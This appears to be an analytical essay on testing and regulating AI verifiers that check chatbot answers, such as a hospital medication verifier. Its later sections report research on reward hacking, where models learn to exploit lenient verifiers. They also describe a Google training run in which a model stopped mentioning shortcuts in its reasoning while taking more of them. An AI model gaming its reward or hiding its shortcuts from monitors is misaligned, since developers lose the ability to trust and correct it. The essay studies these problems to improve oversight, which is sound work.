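| It catches dangerous errors | A test on dangerous replies that pharmacists labelled without seeing its verdicts |
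| It rarely stops right answers | A test on a random sample of right replies |
| It works for every kind of child in the stated use | Separate results for newborns, children with kidney disease and other groups at higher risk |
| It makes wards safer | A trial that counts the medication errors reaching patients |
| It keeps working after the sale | Regular audits of the replies it passed, with reports of any dangerous misses |

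Suppose the maker claims that the verifier misses no more than 1% of dangerous errors. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of 1%, the verifier therefore has to catch about 300 dangerous errors without missing any. If it misses some, the maker needs a larger test:

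| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Dangerous errors needed for a 1% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |

The maker has to fix the size of the test in advance. If the maker could keep adding cases until the results looked good, the bounds would no longer hold. To have a good chance of passing, the verifier also has to be much better than its maker claims. Even a verifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% would get through 300 cases without a miss only 74% of the time.

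These 300 cases are dangerous errors, which are a small share of all replies. If 5 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, the maker would need about 60,000 ordinary replies to find 300 of them. At three minutes per reply, pharmacists would spend 3,000 hours on the labelling. Writing 300 replies with dangerous errors would take them far less time, but these errors might be easier to catch than the chatbot's own. The errors would also have to be varied, because the maker would learn little about other errors from 300 versions of the two-hour interval.

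The same calculation shows why it is hard to test a claim that a verifier works in every field. Suppose a maker spreads the 300 errors evenly over 100 fields, and the verifier catches them all. The maker could claim an average miss rate below 1%. But a hospital needs to know the miss rate for doses, and a test with only three errors from that field can't rule out a miss rate of 63%. To support a 1% claim for each field, the maker would need 30,000 dangerous errors and experts in all 100 fields to label them.

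A buyer can ask for such evidence even where no regulator does. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes that US agencies require it when they buy AI systems. The evidence would include what the seller checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results are. Taylor runs an AI company and earlier helped set up the US government's centre for AI standards.

### Would approval freeze the verifier?

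A verifier may be out of date by the time a regulator approves it. In the economics test by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, the best catch rate rose from 83% to 99% in about five months. If each new model needed a new application, hospitals could be left with a certified verifier much worse than the one anyone else can buy.

Regulators have a partial answer to this. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For the medication verifier, a plan might allow a new underlying model if the updated verifier catches all of 300 new dangerous errors and flags no more than 5% of right answers. The errors have to be new because a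 maker that reuses the same ones could tune the verifier to them, even unintentionally.

The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific, so it might not accept a plan to switch to whichever general model is best next year. A plan also can't extend the verifier to a new use. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after they are sold. Changes to these systems don't require a new assessment if the maker set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them.

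Another EU provision may do more than approval itself to discourage makers from changing their verifiers. A maker that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties start can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A maker could therefore avoid a costly assessment in 2028 by leaving an old verifier unchanged.

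### Questions that cross fields, and fields with few buyers

Some questions involve more than one field. A nurse might ask whether to give a 15-year-old contraception without telling the parents, which involves both medicine and law. A verifier approved for checking doses could correctly pass the dose while the legal advice was wrong. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving verifiers for tasks instead of professions. One such task could be adolescent consent, with both doctors and lawyers labelling the errors. A narrower verifier would have to recognise questions outside its approved use and send them to a person. The maker would need to test that as well, because a verifier that mistakes a legal question for a medical one may not flag it.

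Testing a verifier on 300 dangerous errors costs about as much for a rare disease as for common medicines, but the maker has far fewer customers to pay for it. If regulators allowed only fully tested verifiers, small fields might have none. Regulators could accept a weaker claim in those fields. If a verifier caught all 30 dangerous errors in a smaller test, its maker could claim a miss rate of at most about 10%, which may be much better than no check. The label would have to state that figure so that a specialist clinic didn't assume the verifier was as well tested as one for paracetamol.

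### Testing the verifier or the whole system

A regulator could also count the dangerous replies that reach nurses, since those can harm patients, instead of evaluating the verifier by itself. A hospital with a better chatbot might do well on this measure even with a mediocre verifier. Only a test of the whole system would reveal that pharmacists had stopped reading carefully because they trusted the verifier.

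But testing the whole system takes many more cases. If 5 replies in 1,000 are dangerous and the verifier misses at most 1% of them, at most 1 reply in 20,000 will be dangerous and still get through. To show this directly, the maker would need to follow about 60,000 replies and find no dangerous ones among those that passed. Testing the verifier on 300 planted errors could support the same figure, provided the errors resembled real ones and the maker already knew the chatbot's error rate. Testing the verifier separately also helps locate a fault. Taylor compares this to chipmaking, where a test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer has failed, while measurements along the way show which step went wrong.

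Encryption may be the best precedent for a general approval. Taylor points to FIPS 140, a federal standard under which a US government institute has validated encryption products since 1995. One validation can cover a product's use in both a hospital and a bank, because encrypting a message correctly means the same thing in both places. Some of a verifier's checks are similar, such as redoing a multiplication or confirming that a quotation appears in its source, and a regulator could reasonably approve those once for every field. But pharmacists would still need to set the standard for checking whether a nurse can safely repeat a dose after two hours, because the answer depends on the medicine.

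## Does a verifier keep working as the answering model improves?

An unchanged verifier can catch a smaller share of errors as the chatbot it checks improves. A better chatbot makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to spot. If a developer trains the chatbot on the verifier's verdicts, the chatbot also learns to write whatever the verifier accepts, right or wrong. A hospital that buys a newer chatbot faces only the harder errors, unless the chatbot's developer trained it with a similar verifier.

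### Stronger models make subtler errors

Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models solve thousands of problems and judge solutions from all 15. They compared catch rates only on problems that every model had sometimes got wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which the verifier could notice, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

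Suppose the hospital's old chatbot gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong and its new one gets 100 wrong. At those catch rates, the verifier would pass 96 wrong answers from the old chatbot and 83 from the new one. The new chatbot makes two-thirds fewer errors, but only 14% fewer reach nurses. If the new chatbot got 120 answers wrong, nurses would see more errors than before. The catch rate could drop less on everyday questions, since the tested problems were difficult even for the strongest models.

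Verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on a hard problem their own answer is often wrong. This can be worse than guessing: if a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, which would be half of them by chance.

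Zhou and colleagues also tested two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict. These caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, but their catch rates still fell as the answering models got stronger.

All of these models are now well behind the best ones, and newer verifiers catch far more errors, as the test on economics papers showed. But that test used known errors, so it can't show whether verifiers are improving faster than new models' errors are getting harder to spot.

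### When a stronger verifier helps little

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them. Checking improved steadily with the verifier's ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65% on hard mathematics problems. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted, so a coin toss would score 50%.) Stronger verifiers were hardly better than weak ones on hard questions of general knowledge and logical reasoning.

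Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest when a weak or middling model answered problems of medium difficulty. With a strong answering model, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten percentage points. On logical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strong model's errors, but GPT-4o was slightly better overall because it accepted more correct answers. A hospital that upgrades its chatbot therefore can't assume that a bigger verifier will make up for the lower catch rate.

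How well a verifier works also depends on how much computation it gets. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's code reviewer less and less computation and counted how many known bugs it still found. It found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But its catch rate fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so limiting the computation used for checking may lower a company's catch rate more as AI writes more of its code. The test used bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it leaves out any that both reviewers would miss.

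OpenAI expects the model that writes and reviews this code to get better at both tasks. It checks whether the reviewer is falling behind by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the reviewer was still similarly effective on both. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer can keep making useful comments while missing more bugs.

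### How training turns a verifier's mistakes into targets

When a verifier supplies the reward in training, a wrong answer that it accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so training makes the model write more answers like it, which are rewarded in turn. When a model's reward rises while its real performance falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

In an invented example, 60% of the chatbot's answers are right, 4% contain a kind of error that the verifier always accepts, and 36% contain errors that it always catches. The verifier also rejects one right answer in ten. As a simplification, suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward (0.9 for right answers, 1 for accepted errors and 0 for caught errors), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

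| Rounds of training | Right answers | Accepted errors | Caught errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4% | 36% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 26 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 0.99 |

The chatbot improves in the first round and gets steadily worse after that, but a developer who watched only the reward would think it was still improving.

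This decline happens because the verifier rejects some right answers. If it accepted them all, they would earn the same reward as accepted errors and would still outnumber those errors by 15 to 1.

Researchers disagree about how often training makes such errors more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that training tolerates a fair number of wrong verdicts and any hacking comes from the original model. The opposing view is that training amplifies hacking. In the paper's experiments, hacking increased when the same flaw in the verifier worked on more questions, although the size of the training steps also mattered. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, apparently because it depended on what the model learned on one question carrying over to others. A verifier that makes random mistakes should therefore do less harm than one that makes the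 same mistake on every question.

### Programs and models as training verifiers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared programs and language models as verifiers for training models in mathematics. All of the verifiers had reference answers. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right ones on average because they didn't recognise equivalent forms. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A fixed program can therefore become less accurate as the answering model improves.

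A model trained with the program alone as its verifier averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Adding a small general model to recheck the answers that the program rejected raised the average to 57.3%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that the choice between a program and a language model made little difference for simple numerical answers but a lot for complex ones.

Huang and colleagues then trained the small verifier further in checking answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it failed as a source of rewards for training the answering model. After about 450 steps of that training, its rewards rose sharply while the answers got worse, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a separate check. Training eventually collapsed. Even the best version of the answering model from before the collapse averaged only 55.6%, hardly better than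 with the program alone.

Specialised training doesn't always have this effect. When Huang and colleagues used an xVerify model to set the rewards, the rewards stayed very close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. The small general model also worked well as a source of rewards before its specialised training, but direct tests showed that it had serious weaknesses too. The researchers suspect that their answering model wasn't strong enough to exploit those weaknesses. A verifier that works well when training one model may therefore fail with a better one.

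A similar problem occurs in medicine. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and science questions, with verifiers that scored the answers against rubrics. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel not used in training on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. In medicine, the weaker verifier's rate of giving undeserved credit rose from about 39% to about 64%. The pattern was the same for answering models of three sizes.

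*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested which verifier faults do the most damage by training a small model against seven deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. The model exploited the verifiers that were too lenient. This result supports OpenAI's preference for an over-sensitive verifier in training. It also fits the invented example, where the false alarms would do little harm if the verifier did not also accept some error every time.

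### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make a model's behaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

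During the run, wording about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

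In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had made it stop mentioning them. A verifier that only counted these mentions would have reported a big improvement under the penalty. The experiment was small and wasn't part of any model that Google put into use, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still check the reasoning for shortcuts, as long as what they find doesn't affect the reward.

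### Retraining the verifier alongside the model

A developer can keep a verifier up to date by training it on the answering model's latest mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested a version of this called a prover-verifier game. A large model solved school mathematics problems and earned rewards for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture of solutions that included those from earlier rounds.

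The verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks the researchers tried worked within 8,000 training steps on a verifier built with a hundredth of the large model's computation. A verifier a tenth of that size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately in later rounds. But when the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

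Training was unstable when the verifier was very small, and a verifier as large as the answering model didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This is another reason for caution when one model both writes and checks answers.

Models trained this way were also less accurate than models trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively. To avoid this loss, they have one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier can check it. This system got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. Kim and Lee used small models, though, and didn't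 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models, not to check answers in use. Both versions also need problems with known answers, so a hospital's pharmacists would first have to write correct answers to many questions from nurses.

### Holding back a second verifier

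*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a model twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers not used in training. A model that has learned only to satisfy its training verifier will do well on the first score and badly on the second. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the independent verifier in their experiments. *No Free Checker* also warns that training a model against a verifier changes the answers the verifier later receives, so the verifier's confidence scores may no longer be calibrated. A hospital that uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers a pharmacist should see would then have to reset the threshold.

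A held-back verifier is useful only if it doesn't share the training verifier's mistakes. In the invented example, a held-back verifier that accepted the same error would miss the problem too. A held-back verifier also becomes less independent if the developer keeps using its scores to choose the best version of the model, because this favours versions whose answers it wrongly accepts.

People can provide the independent check by auditing a sample of the verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that corrections based on audits reduced hacking and increased correct answers, though only in simple simulated problems. In the invented example, the average reward after ten rounds is 0.92, but pharmacists who read 50 of the accepted answers would find about nine wrong ones.

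### Is a narrow or a broad verifier easier to keep current?

A general-purpose verifier is easier to improve, because the hospital can switch to a better general model as soon as one comes out. A verifier trained for medicine may need retraining, ideally on labelled errors from the hospital's latest chatbot. Either kind is easier to keep current with new medical advice if it looks facts up, since the hospital then only has to update the drug reference.

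A narrow verifier is easier to retest after the hospital replaces the chatbot, because the pharmacists need new examples of dangerous errors from only one field.

Even these errors take longer to collect as chatbots improve. If a new chatbot makes one dangerous error per 1,000 replies instead of five, pharmacists would need about 15,000 hours instead of 3,000 to find the 300 errors needed to support a claimed 1% miss rate. Reusing the old chatbot's errors would take much less time, but if those are easier to catch, the test will overstate how well the verifier catches the new chatbot's errors.

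A hospital could combine the advantages of domain-specific and general-purpose checking by using a current general model as the verifier and testing it only on the kinds of questions the hospital's chatbot gets. Whenever the hospital replaced the verifier or the chatbot, it would repeat the test with some of the current chatbot's errors.

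## What would a universal verifier need to accomplish?

The phrase "universal verifier" became prominent in August 2025, when The Information published *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*. The article reported that OpenAI used one language model to research and grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises other reporting by The Information, adds that the verifier graded even subjective work such as creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

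A universal verifier would be valuable because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei observes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. If a verifier worked in every field, developers could train models just as directly on tasks that have no answer key.

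### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. After the Olympiad result, Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind it, wrote in a thread quoted by Simon Willison that OpenAI had developed new techniques that made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three said they had used general-purpose techniques and ordinary language instead of Lean. Brown said they probably couldn't give much detail about how they ran the model's work in parallel.

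These comments fit the reports, but they don't confirm that a single verifier graded the answers in training. For the final check, OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists, and three of them read each proof and agreed on whether it was correct.

The Olympiad is also a fairly easy test of universality. Alex Wei, who led the work, told Scientific American that people can agree on whether a proof is correct more easily than they can agree about a poem. Success with proofs is therefore weak evidence that the same technique can judge creative writing.

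Later disclosures have added little. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek discussed verifiers and reward design in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed extending reinforcement learning beyond easily verified fields in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes reinforcement learning in general terms. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a catch rate or false alarm rate for a universal verifier in any field. In its account of its code reviewer, it even favors more specialized verifiers, recommending separate ones for training and for live use within a single field.

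### Judging an answer in any field

A universal verifier would have to judge answers without a reference answer, because most real questions don't have one. Testers can check this ability by hiding known answers from the verifier and comparing its verdicts with those of a judge that can see them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes such a test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. It used samples of 60 questions, enough for a rough check but too few to establish reliability. If the verifier and judge agreed on 80% of the questions, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also compared generic instructions with instructions tailored to each set of questions. If the tailored instructions worked much better, the verifier would still depend on someone who knew the field.

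The verifier would also need the field's facts, either from training or by looking them up. A tester could check this by asking about a drug released after the verifier's training ended. The verifier should catch a wrong dosing interval if it has the drug's official leaflet, and report that it can't tell if it doesn't, since a confident verdict would then be a guess.

A universal verifier would need to apply different standards of proof in different fields. A US court can decide most civil cases on evidence that makes one side's account slightly more likely than not, whereas mathematicians reject a proof with one gap, however likely the theorem is to be true. Testers could present similar evidence in several fields and see whether the verifier's verdicts change where experts' verdicts do. Generic instructions can impose the wrong standard. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable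 Domains* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge to prefer brief answers without long explanations unless the user asks for more. That suits a trivia question, but it might count against a reply that warned a nurse about other medicines containing paracetamol.

Some questions have several acceptable answers, and others have none. If the nurse forgets to give the child's weight, any dose is a guess, and the best reply asks for the weight. A good test would mix questions with one, several and no right answers, and experts would list the acceptable replies to each. The verifier should accept every reply on the list and reject a confident dose for a child of unknown weight. Reference answers don't remove this problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that incomplete or ambiguous references can lead a verifier to select the wrong training data. In training, a universal verifier would also have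 to score an honest "no answer", like the one OpenAI's model gave on the Olympiad's hardest problem, above a plausible but wrong answer.

A universal verifier would need calibrated confidence and a separate verdict for "can't tell". Verifiers don't always have that option. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), for example, instructs its verifier to choose "incorrect" if it can't determine whether an answer is right. This is a cautious rule for training, but in a hospital, a pharmacist wouldn't know whether the verifier had found an error or lacked the knowledge to judge the answer.

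Testers would have to check a universal verifier's calibration separately in each field. Suppose a verifier reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 verdicts on mathematics and 1,000 on law, and is right 98% of the time in mathematics and 82% in law. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because it is right 90% of the time across the two fields. But a law firm that relied on the reported confidence would expect 100 of the 1,000 law verdicts to be wrong, when 180 are.

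### Staying reliable in new fields and new jobs

A universal verifier would have to keep its error rates low even in fields where it had not been trained to check answers. Testers could leave one field out of that training, measure the error rates there, and then repeat this with other fields. Fields included in the training need testing too, because xVerify rejected many correct answers to harder mathematics questions even though its training had included mathematics.

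To support the claim that a verifier misses at most 1% of dangerous errors in every field, its maker would need a very large test. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, covers 285 disciplines, so a test with 300 dangerous errors in each would contain 85,500. The verifier would need a true miss rate of about one in 800,000 to have a 90% chance of catching them all.

The verifier would also have to stay reliable when developers train models on its scores. To test this, a developer could train a model on those scores for longer than usual and have people grade samples of the model's answers to detect reward hacking.

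Finally, one verifier would have to serve both training and live use. A tester could compare it with two verifiers, one tuned for each job, and it should perform nearly as well as each one does at its own job. An adjustable threshold would solve only part of the problem, as with OpenAI's code reviewer.

### General-Reasoner: one trained verifier for many subjects

Most published attempts meet only some of these requirements. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one small verifier to supply rewards in many subjects. They started with about 5 million items from the web and kept questions with clear, short answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote eight solutions to each question. The researchers dropped questions it always got right, which were too easy, and questions it always got wrong, which were often faulty. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from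 physics to finance.

The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on Gemini's solutions and verdicts. It takes the question, the reference answer and the model's short answer, generates reasoning about them, and outputs whether the two answers match. A rule-based program rejected "4.9 N·m" where the reference was "4.9 J", but the verifier accepts it because a newton metre of work is a joule.

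Ma and colleagues compared the program and the trained verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct. The program accepted 22.2% of them and the verifier 78.7%. The verifier did much better but still rejected about one in five. The comparison doesn't measure how often either one catches wrong answers, because it left out answers that Gemini had judged wrong.

The effect on training was much smaller. After 120 training steps with the trained verifier, a model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 58.1% after the same training with the program. On SuperGPQA, the scores were 30.5% and 30.1%.

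The benefit of the full training also varied a lot by subject, as these MMLU-Pro scores for a model with 4 billion parameters show:

| Subject | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 33.1% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Mathematics | 67.8% | 81.6% | 13.8 |
| Health | 49.1% | 61.0% | 11.9 |
| Engineering | 44.8% | 50.9% | 6.1 |
| Law | 26.0% | 29.2% | 3.2 |

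These are scores for the answering model, so they don't show how well the verifier judged each subject. One possible reason for the small gain in law is that many legal questions depend on knowing a particular rule, which practice at reasoning doesn't provide. The training questions may also have included little law.

General-Reasoner's verifier works across subjects but needs a reference answer for every question. It isn't designed to judge answers without one, which is the hardest requirement for a universal verifier.

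### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can extend training to questions without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to score answers during training.

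The simplest score is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns, much as in HealthBench. If the only criterion is "matches the reference answer", a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, which is the usual reward in mathematics. The same format therefore works for both an arithmetic problem and a letter to a patient, but the criteria need to fit the question. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list of criteria for every question, the results were worse because the list missed what each question required.

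In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. This raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, relative to a judge that scored answers without a rubric. The HealthBench figure may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so the model could have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy.

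A separate experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| With no aids | 23.9% |
| By comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With a rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| With a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| With a rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

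The third row matters most for a universal verifier. A model-written rubric produced about two-thirds as much improvement without a reference answer as with one.

Some generative reward models, which write an evaluation before they give a score, also write their own criteria for each question. This design needs the least help from experts, but a model can't write a criterion for a danger it hasn't learned about. Its rubric for the nurse's question might omit the interval between doses. Newer methods are designed to improve the criteria during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites one called EvoLM, in which the rubrics develop alongside the model.

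Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports that combining answer-key rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

Other verifiers are called universal but are mostly limited to particular domains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, built one for images and other visual results, with a test in 16 categories. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* describes a Microsoft system that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It wrongly accepted close to zero failed attempts, compared with more than 45% and more than 22% for two earlier checkers. It works partly by examining every screenshot, which wouldn't help with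 the nurse's question.

### VeriFree: training without a verifier

Training a model in many subjects may not require a verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*. The model reasons about a question, and the software then replaces its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the model would have given the reference answer after that reasoning.

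Suppose the reference answer to a question about the child's dose is "180 mg". After multiplying correctly, the model gives "180 mg" a probability of 90%. A verifier would see one answer at a time and return a reward of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. VeriFree uses 0.9 directly. In general, if only one answer is correct, the average reward from a perfect verifier is:

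`Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z)`

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning, y is a possible answer, y* is the reference answer, and π is the probability the model assigns. The term 1{y = y*} is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for any other, so only the reference answer's term remains in the sum. VeriFree therefore has the same target as a perfect verifier, without the random variation from sampling an answer.

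Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared VeriFree with training that used General-Reasoner's verifier:

| Size of model (parameters) | MMLU-Pro, with verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, with verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | 65.9% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree matched or slightly beat the verifier in every comparison. It also used less computing power and had no separate verifier for the model to exploit. So developers may gain little from a better general verifier for questions with short known answers.

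The result doesn't extend to most uses of a universal verifier. VeriFree needs a reference answer, and the researchers kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The probability of any particular long answer is tiny. If the reference were a 200-token reply to the nurse and the model gave each token an 80% chance, the reward would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even if the model's own reply were excellent. VeriFree also can't act as a safeguard, because it only trains a model and doesn't check answers once the model is in use.

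### Arguments for a single verifier

General models improve quickly, and a universal verifier could improve with them. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods therefore still work on these tasks but take longer. Todd is discussing how well AI can do such tasks rather than check them, and the answering models' errors will also get subtler. But a model that understands a field better should generally be better at judging work in it. Todd acknowledges that a few abilities, including conceptual reasoning and creative writing, may be improving more slowly.

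Much of the skill in checking is also shared across fields. Verifiers for medicine and law both need to redo calculations, notice contradictions, and decide whether a source supports a claim. There is some evidence that training carries over between subjects. Ma and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% on mathematics tests after training on all subjects and 48.6% after training on mathematics alone, though a smaller model did slightly better with mathematics alone. VeriFree also improved a model's mathematics without using any mathematics questions in training. These experiments trained models to answer questions, so they only suggest that skill in checking would carry over too.

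A single verifier would also let different fields benefit from the same improvements. If a law firm found that the verifier accepted citations that didn't support the claims they were attached to, the developer could fix the fault for hospitals at the same time. Small fields would benefit most, since a clinic for a rare disease could never pay for its own verifier.

### Arguments against

A fix to a shared verifier helps everyone who uses it, but a fault also affects them all. If hospitals, banks and law firms used separate verifiers, a new kind of error might get past only one of them. If they all used the same verifier, the error would get past it everywhere, and nobody would have a different verdict to compare. Researchers already guard against this on a small scale. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used two more judges from other model families to regrade some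 of the answers and rule out systematic mistakes by the first judge.

Using one verifier for both training and live checks makes this worse, because a model trained against the verifier can learn to make the errors that the verifier will later miss in live checks. Requiring one verifier to do both jobs therefore conflicts with the need for an independent check, unless the verifier has almost no errors that a model could learn to exploit.

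A verifier can't work out some facts from general knowledge, such as whether a particular child had paracetamol an hour ago or whether a court overturned a ruling last week. However good the model is, it needs access to the right records to check them.

Standards of proof are easier to supply because experts can write them down. But experts disagree, so a universal verifier would have to apply different standards in different settings, for example by following each hospital's own policy. Using one standard everywhere would make the verifier simpler to build, but it would be wrong in many settings.

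Some questions depend on values. Suppose a family asks whether a patient should continue a treatment that would probably add a few weeks of life but cause severe side effects. Two doctors could agree on every fact and still give different advice. A verifier could check the facts and whether the reply explains both options fairly, but if it marked one choice as correct, it would impose one set of values on every family. Creative writing raises a milder version of this problem, because if developers trained all their models with one verifier, the models might learn the same taste.

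### Does a general model with specialist tools count as universal?

A general model could look up a dosing interval in a drug reference, send a proof to Lean, and apply a bank's own rules to a loan. Whether such a system counts as universal depends on whether a universal verifier may use outside sources and tools. If the model must contain all the knowledge it needs, no verifier will ever qualify, because patients' records change every day. That would also exclude the verifier The Information described, which reportedly researches the answers it grades.

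Judging the whole system seems more sensible. Brown takes a similar view of mathematics, saying that a general AI could benefit from working with a narrow system such as Lean.

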